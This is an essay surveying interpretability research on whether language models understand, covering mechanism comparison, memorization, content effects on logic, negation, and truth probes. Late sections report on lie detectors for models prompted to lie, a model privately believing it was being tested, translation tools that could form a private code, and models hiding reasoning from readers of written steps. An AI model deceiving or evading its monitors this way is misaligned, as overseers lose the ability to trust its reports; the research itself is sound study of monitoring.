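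Putnam similarly argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that with enough freedom to decide which physical states count as which computational states, even a rock runs every simple program. The match between a random network and an algorithm is more troubling because it survives interventions, which philosophers had hoped would rule out such cases. A complicated mapping can itself perform the algorithm's computation, just as a flexible probe can. So the claim that a network implements an algorithm is informative only if we limit which mappings are allowed, and that limit is an assumption about how networks store information.

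### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Asking only whether two networks work alike can avoid some of these difficulties. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't examine every such network, so they create a sample by altering the parts of a network that don't affect how it does the task. Each altered network should work in the same way as the original.

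They then check whether the network and its relative are closer to each other than to a second network. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's. They do this in both directions for n rounds, count the number of times s that the relatives are closer, and compute

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The congruity is 0 if the relatives are always closer, since s is then 2n, and 1 if the second network is closer half the time, as another relative would be.

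Sun and Toneva tried this on a task whose mechanisms they already knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built them into transformers. Four programs sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Across 100 variants of each program, congruity was high between variants of the same program, but averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Congruity therefore detected the multiple realization they had built in. Task scores would hardly have separated the networks, since all were at least 96% accurate.

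Sun and Toneva also applied the test to language models that choose the right name in sentences about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is some of the best evidence that trained language models can perform the same task by different mechanisms. However, a few pairs from different families were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

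The method still relies on earlier work to determine which parts of a network don't matter. It also can't identify the shared mechanism, so researchers can't assign a tier with it alone. But it could let them apply a grade from a small model they have studied to a large one they haven't.

### The same picture from an orderly and a disorderly network

Two networks with the same accuracy can still differ in the few cases they get wrong. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues came close to comparing networks that give the same output for every input. They studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its color, so the researchers could compare the output across the whole picture.

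Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures. These networks reproduced the pictures almost exactly but were organized differently inside. In the network people had bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed sensible. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization fractured, in roughly Freeborn's sense, and entangled, meaning that it mixes things that should vary separately.

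Dr Decode would say that only the bred network has grasped that a skull has a jaw and two matching sides. Dr Benchmark has to rate the networks equally if she looks only at the pictures. But she could point out that changing a weight reveals the difference, and learning consists of changing weights. The orderly, bred network may therefore be better at learning to draw a different skull, which is also an ability. Kumar and colleagues suspect that disorder like the other network's limits how well large models generalize and keep learning, but experiments on networks that each draw a single picture can't establish that.

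The experiment complicates the argument from multiple realizability because two mechanisms can produce the same output without being equally good realizations of the same understanding. In Putnam's example, an octopus feels pain despite having a different nervous system from ours, but matching the output of a system that understands is not enough to show that a network understands.

### Defining the tiers by what their parts do

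Beckmann and Queloz can reply that their tiers don't depend on circles or directions. They call features "functionally analogous" to human concepts, and different mechanisms can fill the same functional role. Hu and colleagues similarly expect some explanations to hold at the level of the algorithm even when the components that carry it out change. This seems the best answer to Putnam's argument, but it doesn't resolve the other half of Block's dilemma, which is that if we describe a role too loosely, a system will fill it merely by behaving correctly.

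An internal state fills the role of a concept if many inputs produce it and many outputs depend on it. That state could be a direction, a group of neurons or a wider region of activations. A table with separate entries for "cat" and "Katze" might answer every question just as well without having such a state. Researchers could tell the difference by changing how a system treats "cat" and checking whether its treatment of "Katze" changes too. The criterion is therefore distinct from behavior, provided that the system's own later processing uses the state as a single unit. Otherwise, as Sutter and colleagues' proof suggests, researchers could use a complex enough mapping to group the table's separate entries and count them as one state.

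For states of the world, the answer depends on the kind of fact. A record of an Othello board has a distinctive role, because changing one square should affect every move that depends on it. A network's record can fill this role whether it represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours." A table that went straight from lists of moves to legal replies would have no such record to edit. A fixed fact has a less distinctive role. If a model uses one stored link between Poland and Warsaw in many wordings and inferences, an edit to that link will carry over to all of them. But if a fact comes up in only one question, storing the link amounts to little more than being able to answer that question, so the criterion adds almost nothing to an ordinary test.

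Principles have the clearest role in theory, which is to handle a whole class of cases with one procedure. The Clock and the Pizza both do this. A table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 doesn't, although it gives the same answers. But it is hard to say what counts as one procedure. Even the table has one if "find the pair and read off the answer" counts. The Pizza has several when described in enough detail, because it needs more than one circle to make up for each circle's blind spots.

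Wu and colleagues' proofs suggest a way to settle this without prescribing a mechanism. We could ask whether knowing how a system works lets us guarantee its answers with less effort than checking them one by one. Knowing that a system uses a table doesn't help, because any entry could be wrong whatever the others are. When many cases share a mechanism, checking that mechanism covers them all, whatever it is. But such a proof depends on researchers having found the right explanation, and Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee for about half of their networks, though these were as accurate as the rest. Passing the test would therefore be good evidence that a network has a general procedure, but a network might fail only because nobody has understood it yet.

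## How to judge a system that mixes general mechanisms with shortcuts

A single network can use several mechanisms at once to do a task. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorized last digit, and Othello-GPT works out the board with many local rules. Beckmann and Queloz call an LLM a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and range from word-for-word recall to general procedures. If only some of the mechanisms behind an answer count as understanding, it is unclear whether the model understood the question.

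### Two routes to "basketball"

Researchers at Anthropic traced how a small language model with 18 layers completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of." The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and two routes contributed to this answer. One started from "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of sports in general, including football. The other started from Jordan's name, raised the score of "basketball" and lowered the score of "football." When the researchers suppressed the features at the start of either route, the score of "basketball" dropped sharply, but the other route changed much less. The two routes therefore work largely separately, and their effects add up at the end.

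Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a similar pattern in the open model Pythia-2.8B, using a small set of facts they wrote by hand. They measured how much each attention head added to the score of each possible next word, and how much of that came from the subject of the sentence or from the words requesting a fact about it. Some heads draw mainly on the subject. One of these raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads draw mainly on the request, and raise the scores of much the same list of sports whoever the athlete is. Some heads draw on both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right kind. Most of these components could not do the task alone.

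A combination like this can still follow a general rule. Chughtai and colleagues imagine a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "no" always scores 1.5. For 12, "yes" wins by 2 to 1.5. For 8 or 9, "no" wins by 1.5 to 1. Neither part tests for divisibility by 6, but together they give the right answer for every whole number. The five frequencies in the modular addition network combine in the same way. So finding several partial mechanisms behind an answer is not enough reason to doubt that a model understands. There is reason to doubt it when the mechanisms agree on familiar cases but would disagree on others.

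### Removing the weights that few inputs need

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a mixture across a whole model. They sorted directions in its weights by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If a small move δ raises the loss on input i by about ½cᵢδ², the average curvature over N inputs is

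(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N.

Suppose a model uses one direction only to recite a single passage. Its curvature might be 200 on that passage and 0 on 999 other inputs, for an average of 0.2. A direction with a curvature of 2 on all thousand inputs would have an average ten times as high. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore stop recitation before it harms anything the model does often.

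They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, and estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens. In three late layers, they kept the parts of two MLP weight matrices that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards, it could recite 3.4%. For a set of memorized historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less:

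| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The result for mathematics is a reason not to read this table as a ranking from understanding down to rote memory. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized its sums, or that exact calculation may need directions the model uses for little else. If the second explanation is right, the edit damaged a genuine procedure for adding.

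Curvature measures how widely a model uses a mechanism, not how good the mechanism is. An LLM's circuit for clock arithmetic could have low average curvature because few texts require it, while a crude rule about common words could have high curvature. The results for facts fit this interpretation. Accuracy at naming who runs a company fell by 78%, but accuracy at naming a country's largest city, a much more common kind of fact, hardly changed. The study is good evidence that recitation and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights, but it can't show which of the surviving mechanisms amount to understanding.

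### When plausible content interferes with logic

Even a general circuit may not determine the answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are." They measured the lead of the right answer over the most tempting wrong one:

lead = score(C) − score(B).

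Some attention heads attend to the first premise and push the model toward repeating B. Others detect that B has appeared twice. A head in a middle layer then lowers the score of B, and later heads carry C to the end of the sentence. When the researchers switched off this circuit, C's lead over B shrank. When they switched off all the other heads instead, the model did as well as before. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters.

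The researchers then replaced the letters with words. Some arguments had true premises, such as "All men are humans," and others had false ones, such as "All people are blond." The circuit was necessary for both kinds but sufficient only when the premises were true. In another test, they changed the subject of the argument, which should not affect the choice between B and C. The average lead stayed the same with letters but fell by 0.66 with words, where the effect varied widely. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the world contaminates its reasoning.

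Beckmann and Queloz go further and describe the formal circuit as "drowned out" by mechanisms that respond to content. The experiment only partly supports this. If the other heads had only drowned out the circuit, switching them off should have improved the model's answers to arguments with false premises. But the circuit alone did worse than the whole model, so some of the other heads must have been helping.

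The circuit is also limited, so crediting it with a grasp of logic would be generous even if nothing interfered with it. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms of argument and found the circuit both necessary and sufficient for only five, including all four on which the model was right at least 60% of the time. On three of the others, the model was right less than 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as a way of correcting an error, unlike the rules of inference a logician would apply.

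Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, measured how much an argument's content interferes with judgments of its validity in eight models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They generated about 16,000 arguments and asked the models whether each was valid. One argument concludes from "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" that "some apples are institutions." The test counts this argument as valid, though it sounds absurd. To calculate a model's content effect, they averaged two gaps in its accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments that were equally plausible.

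The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was right 58% of the time and had a content effect of 44 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 89% of the time and had a content effect of 5 points. Steering reduced the effect in most models. To steer a model, the researchers took the average difference between its activations for correct and incorrect answers, and added a multiple of that difference to its activations on new arguments. This raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy to 74% and cut its content effect to 6 points.

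Pushing Llama 3.2 3B's activations in a fixed direction did not help, so Valentino and colleagues chose the direction separately for each argument. They compared the model's activations with those for labeled examples, guessed from the closest matches whether the argument was valid, and pushed accordingly. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. But the push mainly helped turn that guess into the model's answer. The gain therefore shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model had not been using well, rather than that the model had become better at logic.

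### Four ways to give credit

The verdict depends on the rule we use, as a made-up case can show. Suppose we ask an LLM the well-known riddle about what happens to the water level in a glass when a floating ice cube melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and melts into exactly that much water.

Three mechanisms contribute to the model's answer. A general circuit compares how much water the contents of the glass push aside before and after melting. A shortcut favors "stays the same" whenever a question sounds like a trick. The model has also memorized the riddle. The rest of the model favors "rises," because texts about melting ice often mention rising seas.

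We then ask about a block of ice in a bath, in wording the model has never seen. Next we return to the glass but freeze a pebble into the ice, which still floats. Now the water level falls when the ice melts, because the pebble displaces less water at the bottom of the glass than it did when the ice held it up.

| Source of the score | Original riddle | New wording | Pebble in the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
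| General circuit | 2 for "same" | 2 for "same" | 2 for "falls" |
| Shortcut | 1 for "same" | 1 for "same" | 1 for "same" |
| Memorized riddle | 4 for "same" | 0 | 2 for "same" |
| Rest of the model | 2.5 for "rises" | 2.5 for "rises" | 2.5 for "rises" |
| Most likely answer | "Same," 99% | "Same," 60% | "Same," 51% |
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No |

The percentages come from the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, which gives an answer with score s a probability proportional to eˢ.

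If we grade the model by the best mechanism present, it understands floating in all three cases, including the one it gets wrong. This standard might be useful to a developer, since it identifies a good circuit that further training could strengthen, but it is far too lenient for anyone who has to rely on the model's answer.

We could instead credit whichever mechanism contributes most to the model's answer. We would then say that the model recalled the answer to the original riddle, understood the reworded one, and relied on memory again when it got the pebble wrong. But the answer may not depend on the mechanism that contributes most. In the original case, "same" would still beat "rises" by 3 to 2.5 without the memorized riddle. We also couldn't use this rule to judge the model that tests for divisibility by 6, because its two parts contribute equally to every correct "yes."

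We could also credit whatever mechanism still works when the case changes. When the wording changes, the memorized riddle no longer contributes, but the general circuit still works and the model still gets the right answer. The circuit therefore seems to deserve the credit, although without the point from the shortcut, its 2 points would lose to the 2.5 for "rises". With the pebble, the circuit supports the right answer but the model gives the wrong one. The verdict therefore depends on which changes we consider. The model passes if we only want to know whether it can handle new wording, but it fails if we want to know whether it understands why the level stays the same, because the pebble is a better test of that.

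The last option is to judge the whole system, as Freeborn does when he assigns understanding to everything a developer deploys. By that standard, the model partly understands floating, because it can handle new wording but not a change in the physics. We usually judge people this way too, since we don't ask which part of a pupil's brain produced her answer. But a verdict on the whole system does not explain its mistakes. Someone who knew that the model had memorized the riddle would expect it to have trouble with questions that closely resemble famous ones.

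No single rule suits every purpose, but the best way to decide whether to rely on a model is to judge the whole system over a stated range of changes. In Queloz and Beckmann's later terms, this model has a good mechanism for floating but a poor hold on it, because other mechanisms can outweigh it.

### What the mixture does to trust

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that mixing general mechanisms with shortcuts weakens the trust that understanding normally justifies. If a person solves several problems about floating, we expect her to solve the pebble problem too, because few people could memorize enough cases to do well without understanding them. An LLM can store an enormous number of memorized answers and shortcuts, so the same performance is weaker evidence of understanding. Finding a general circuit inside the model doesn't fully restore our trust, because other mechanisms may outweigh it.

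One reply is that people rely on heuristics too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that people and models make similar mistakes with syllogisms. Both tend to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable, whether or not it follows from the premises. On simpler inferences, content made little difference to either. We don't conclude from these mistakes that people have no understanding of logic.

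Beckmann and Queloz answer that people can override their heuristics and try to explain many facts with few principles, whereas the mechanisms in an LLM seem to work mostly in isolation, without central control. The point about overriding heuristics is more convincing. A student who rejects the argument about apples and institutions can usually see her mistake once someone tells her to ignore what the words mean. The search for a few principles is more typical of science than of most people who understand something. A plumber can understand very well why pipes burst without wanting to unify that knowledge with anything else.

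Self-correction is also where newer models differ most from the ones in these experiments. GPT-2 Medium had to complete each syllogism immediately, whereas developers now train models to reason at length in writing before they answer. On the pebble problem, such a model might first write that the pebble will sink when the ice melts. That sentence makes the problem look less like the famous riddle, so the memorized answer may have less influence on the next step. A model that proves a new theorem has to avoid or correct plausible but invalid steps throughout the proof. The ability to override a misleading heuristic therefore no longer separates people from LLMs as clearly as Beckmann and Queloz suggest.

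Writing out the steps doesn't remove the mixture, however. *How to Think Step-by-Step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2 7B used several parallel pathways to produce answers even when reasoning step by step. Some drew on the original question and others on the steps the model had already written. Valentino and colleagues also cite earlier work in which written reasoning made models more accurate on logical problems without fully removing the influence of content. These results come from older models, so they are weak evidence about models that developers have since trained to check their own reasoning.

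Trust in a reasoning model should depend on how reliably it detects its own errors, which may vary by subject. The edited OLMo model wrote correct working about the sheep, then added the numbers incorrectly and did not flag the error. A second calculation or a proof checker can catch an error like that in mathematics, but a plausible mistake in a medical diagnosis may go undetected through every written step because nothing else in the text conflicts with it.

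## Whether internal evidence settles more than behavioral tests

Researchers who can't tell from a model's written steps whether a diagnosis is right may hope to tell from the model's activations. How much they gain depends on which explanations of the model's success behavioral tests haven't ruled out.

### Three explanations of a right answer

Suppose a model always picks the right animal when asked which one on a list is not a mammal. It may have memorized the answers, or it may use a shortcut, such as picking the animal whose name appeared least often near the word "mammal" in its training data. Or it may have a general mechanism for working out what "not" excludes in any subject.

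New questions are strong evidence against memorization, because a model can't recall an answer it has never seen. They are weaker evidence against a shortcut, which also works on new questions of a familiar kind. To rule out this shortcut, testers could include the solenodon, a mammal that few texts mention. But they have to think of the shortcut first, and a perfect score still leaves some doubt. If a model fails on a proportion p of such questions, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is

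(1 − p)ⁿ,

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. So 300 right answers without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and they don't tell us about questions of other kinds.

Internal evidence and behavioral tests have nearly opposite strengths. Researchers who trace an answer back through the network may find a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. But they can seldom show that no other mechanism is at work, because the rest of the network may compensate for whatever they remove. Hu and colleagues compare this to an experiment on zebra finches. Silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, but a bird with permanent damage to the region recovers, so whether the region seems necessary depends on how and when researchers test it.

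| Explanation | Behavior that counts against it | Internal evidence that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Right answers to questions that were not in the training data | The answers survive the removal of weights used for recitation |
| Shortcut | Right answers where the shortcut would mislead | The answers survive the removal of the shortcut |
| General mechanism | Failures when only the wording or subject changes | Separate parts of the network handle each kind of case |

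### Where looking inside helps

Internal evidence is most obviously useful when two systems score the same on a test. For example, Sun and Toneva could distinguish networks that sort from networks that count, although all passed the same test.

A score also means less if the training data contained the test's questions, a problem called contamination. Researchers could then remove the weights that a model uses mainly for recitation, as Merullo and colleagues did with OLMo-2, and see whether its score falls. But their edit also damaged the model's arithmetic, so a lower score wouldn't prove that the model had been reciting. Writing new questions is usually easier and gives a clearer result. Internal evidence matters more when nobody can write new questions, for example because doctors have recorded only a few dozen cases of a disease.

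The greatest potential advantage of internal evidence is in predicting failures that nobody has seen yet. In the most convincing studies, researchers find a mechanism, derive a prediction from it, and only then check the behavior, as Tang and colleagues did with the tag that suppresses removed objects.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, made a similar prediction about training. They gave six open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of a right and a wrong answer. The models scored the right answer higher in 92–97% of sentences without "not" but in only 45–58% of those with it. A result near 50% could mean that the models were guessing, or that something pushed them toward the answer that would be right without "not" but was outweighed about half the time.

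The researchers found attention in the later layers that pushed the models this way. They reasoned that if the models had learned this bias during training, earlier copies should show it too. In saved copies of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply early in training before recovering, which guessing would not explain. When the researchers stopped the late attention heads from drawing on the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69% across the six models. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best choice of layer for each model. Even so, the models could process negation better than their answers suggested.

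Someone who looked only at outputs could have suspected this. A model's lead is the score of the answer that is correct with "not" minus the score of the other answer. If adding "not" raises the lead from −3 to −0.5, the model still answers wrongly but has responded to the word. Zhou and colleagues found that the lead rose in 95–98% of pairs. Measuring the lead requires only the model's output scores, but it couldn't have shown which layers caused the errors.

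Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, identified a failure in how models handle negation and then tried to correct it. They took questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, more often when they had been confident in it.

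The researchers then studied four of the open models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. Under negation, some attention heads attended less to "Spain," which weakened the recall of "Madrid." Other heads kept the answer within the right category, a city. Neurons in the MLP layers promoted a particular answer from that category, such as "Paris," but did not reliably adjust for the answer the question had excluded. The model can therefore fail because the suppression is too weak to overcome a confident answer, or because the promoted answer is the one it should avoid.

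Yoon and colleagues therefore trained the model to exaggerate its own response to "not." They set target scores by computing

target = plain + β × (negated − plain),

where "plain" and "negated" are the scores of the possible answers without and with the negation. Suppose Madrid beats Paris by 10 to 4 without "not" and by 8 to 7 with it. With β = 2, the targets are 6 for Madrid and 10 for Paris. The method increases β until another answer wins by a margin, which is larger when the model was more confident of the original.

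The researchers used a new method to train Gemma 3 12B on questions from one benchmark. On five others, the share of cases in which the model changed its answer rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The researchers think the problem is partly a fixed preference, but that rise alone is poor evidence for this, because ordinary training on examples of acceptable answers raised the share to 86.5%. Questions whose original answer was also the model's favorite substitute provide better evidence. On these, ordinary training cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while the new method raised it to 40.2%. If a fixed preference is part of the problem, training that strengthens it should make these questions harder.

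### What internal evidence takes from behavior

The two studies of negation describe different mechanisms. Zhou and colleagues think that models mainly construct a representation of what the negated phrase leaves open, so that "not gas" becomes something like "solid." They translated the output of attention in nine middle layers into words and asked another LLM whether any of the top ten words in each layer fitted the negated phrase. At least one did in more than 80% of examples. More than 30% showed signs that the model was suppressing the excluded idea. The test was lenient because each example had ninety words that could match, but it was equally lenient for both mechanisms.

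The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. "Not gas" suggests liquids and solids, but "not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite for a model to construct, so the model has to get its answer some other way. Researchers who studied only one kind of sentence could easily mistake the mechanism they found for the way models handle negation in general.

Researchers also judge most interventions by their effect on the output. Yoon and colleagues identified a direction for negation by averaging the change that a negating word made to the activations. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so they concluded that the model uses it. Unsuitable questions would have made this result unreliable, just as they would in a behavioral test.

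A probe depends on behavior even earlier, through its labels. To find where a model represents truth, researchers label some sentences "true" and others "false." *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* points out that nearly the same labels might fit "widely believed by experts." The probe can't separate these properties unless the researchers include sentences on which the two properties differ.

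### The dispute over truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a classifier could predict from an LLM's activations whether a statement was true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such classifiers failed on sentences containing "not." A classifier that had learned to detect truth should have classified both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true.

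Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, assembled simple statements to test whether such probes detect truth or something else, such as how probable a sentence is. For statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that detected probable text would therefore seem to detect truth in ordinary sentences and falsehood in negated ones.

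They found that the problem diminished in larger models and later layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in the 70B model the two directions were the same. Within the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations started out opposed, became perpendicular in later layers, and finally aligned.

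Marks and Tegmark also tested the effects of changing a model's activations. They asked a model whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada was true or false, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same statement about Toronto. Replacing them at the end of the sentence shifted the answer toward "TRUE," which suggests that the model stores its assessment of the whole statement there. They could also make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false by changing its activations. Two ways of training a probe gave about the same accuracy but found directions with different effects on the model's answers.

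In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that truth occupies two directions. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation, their proposal amounts to

activation = t × g + t × p × q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is one that reverses under negation. Suppose the two are perpendicular. A probe that takes the average difference between true and false ordinary statements will point along g + q. On a negated statement, its score will be

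t × (‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

If g is longer than q, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if q is longer, it labels true statements false and false ones true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this whole sequence within Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the false statement always ranked higher. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary city statements scored nearly 0 on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers generalized well.

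| Layer | Truth-related variation explained by g | Truth-related variation explained by q |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 10% | About 38% |
| 12 | About 33% | About 33% |
| Middle layers | More than q | Declining |

Bürger's team had analyzed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed way of representing truth. Their result also suggests that researchers disagreed partly because they had examined different layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues had already suggested that a probe's success on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

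The general direction also has limits. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany," followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Asking the models to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions. For simple facts, the new directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and the study did not check whether the directions affected the models' output.

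*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation of why such a direction might develop. In its toy data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, so a model could predict the next statement better by tracking whether the earlier ones were true. A one-layer transformer trained on this data first memorized individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones. A direction learned this way might represent whether the text is reliable as much as whether the statement is true.

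Some models separate true from false in simple factual statements, with or without "not," but nobody has found a single direction in their activations that does this for every task. Researchers made progress by finding sentences that distinguish truth from other properties a probe might detect. The early probes had, in effect, learned a shortcut, and testers used these sentences to expose it, just as they would test a language model for shortcuts.

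Detecting a lie is harder still, since the model has to believe the opposite of what it outputs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He then tested detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs he had verified from their written reasoning. Those that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning averaged 82% accuracy across the two classes, partly because the study had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

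### The tools in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now favors work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Complete explanations have proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

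These changes don't mean researchers can safely return to judging models by behavior alone. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only the written steps will miss more of it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one translation tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't require the description to be true in the ordinary sense, so the two models could in principle use words as a private code.

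The researchers found, however, that the descriptions became more informative during training. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. Such unstated beliefs are particularly hard to detect with behavioral tests. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, which seems the right standard for a tool whose training doesn't reward true descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another improved way to read concepts from a model's middle layers, but ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

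Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic about explaining networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image network. He writes that with ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons in language models also have short descriptions and behave predictably. If they are right, researchers can avoid some of the doubts about sparse autoencoders by studying neurons directly, but they would still have to work out how large groups of neurons combine to produce one answer.

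In their November survey, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioral tests handle badly, and they warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say in advance what operation a part of a model performs, and which later activations should and should not change when they disturb that part. For now, it seems best to treat an internal finding about a large model as a lead until a different method or a successful prediction confirms it.

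### A protocol for "this model understands negation"

Researchers could apply that advice to a single claim. They would first narrow it to the claim that the model treats "not," "never" and similar English words as excluding what they apply to, whatever the subject. Words such as "unhappy" would need a separate claim. Before running any tests, they would also record which results would count against the narrowed claim. The thresholds below are illustrative.

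A reader might take the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a slip, so the test set should include natural questions, such as which of several medicines is not safe to take with alcohol. People should answer the questions too, to show which ones are ambiguous. The set also has to be large, because with only 18 sentence pairs, one mistake changes the score by nearly six percentage points. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) enlarged a negation test from 18 pairs to 750 and a role-reversal test from 44 pairs to 750. Scores on the larger tests were 20–57% lower.

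The researchers would use half of the questions to look for a mechanism and lock the other half away. On the first half, they would compute a negation direction,

d = average of (activation with "not" − activation without "not").

Then they would write down what should happen on the locked questions when they subtract or add d, and which questions the model should get wrong.

| Test on the locked questions | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
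|---|---|---|
| Negated versions of questions the model answers correctly | At least 95% right in every subject | Below 80% in any subject |
| Questions that exclude the model's favorite substitute | About as accurate as the rest | Much less accurate |
| Ways of negating that the first half didn't contain | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy drops sharply |
| Subtracting d from a negated question | The original answer usually returns, and random directions of the same length rarely bring it back | It returns only with familiar wording |
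| Adding d to a question without "not" | The model gives an answer that the negated question allows | The model gives the same favorite even when the question excludes it |
| Failures predicted from the mechanism | The model gets those questions wrong more often than others | The predictions do no better than chance |

The researchers should repeat the interventions in several layers, because results from a single layer can be misleading, as they were with truth probes. They should also remove the mechanism in more than one way, in case other parts of the model compensate.

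If a model fails the behavioral tests, the claim that it understands is false of the model as people use it, even if researchers find a good mechanism inside it. They could then say only that the model has the mechanism but doesn't reliably use it. If the model passes but the internal results are unclear, they should claim only that it is competent on the kinds of question they tested, and leave the mechanism open. The broader claim of understanding needs both kinds of evidence, and one clear class of failures should be enough to withdraw it.

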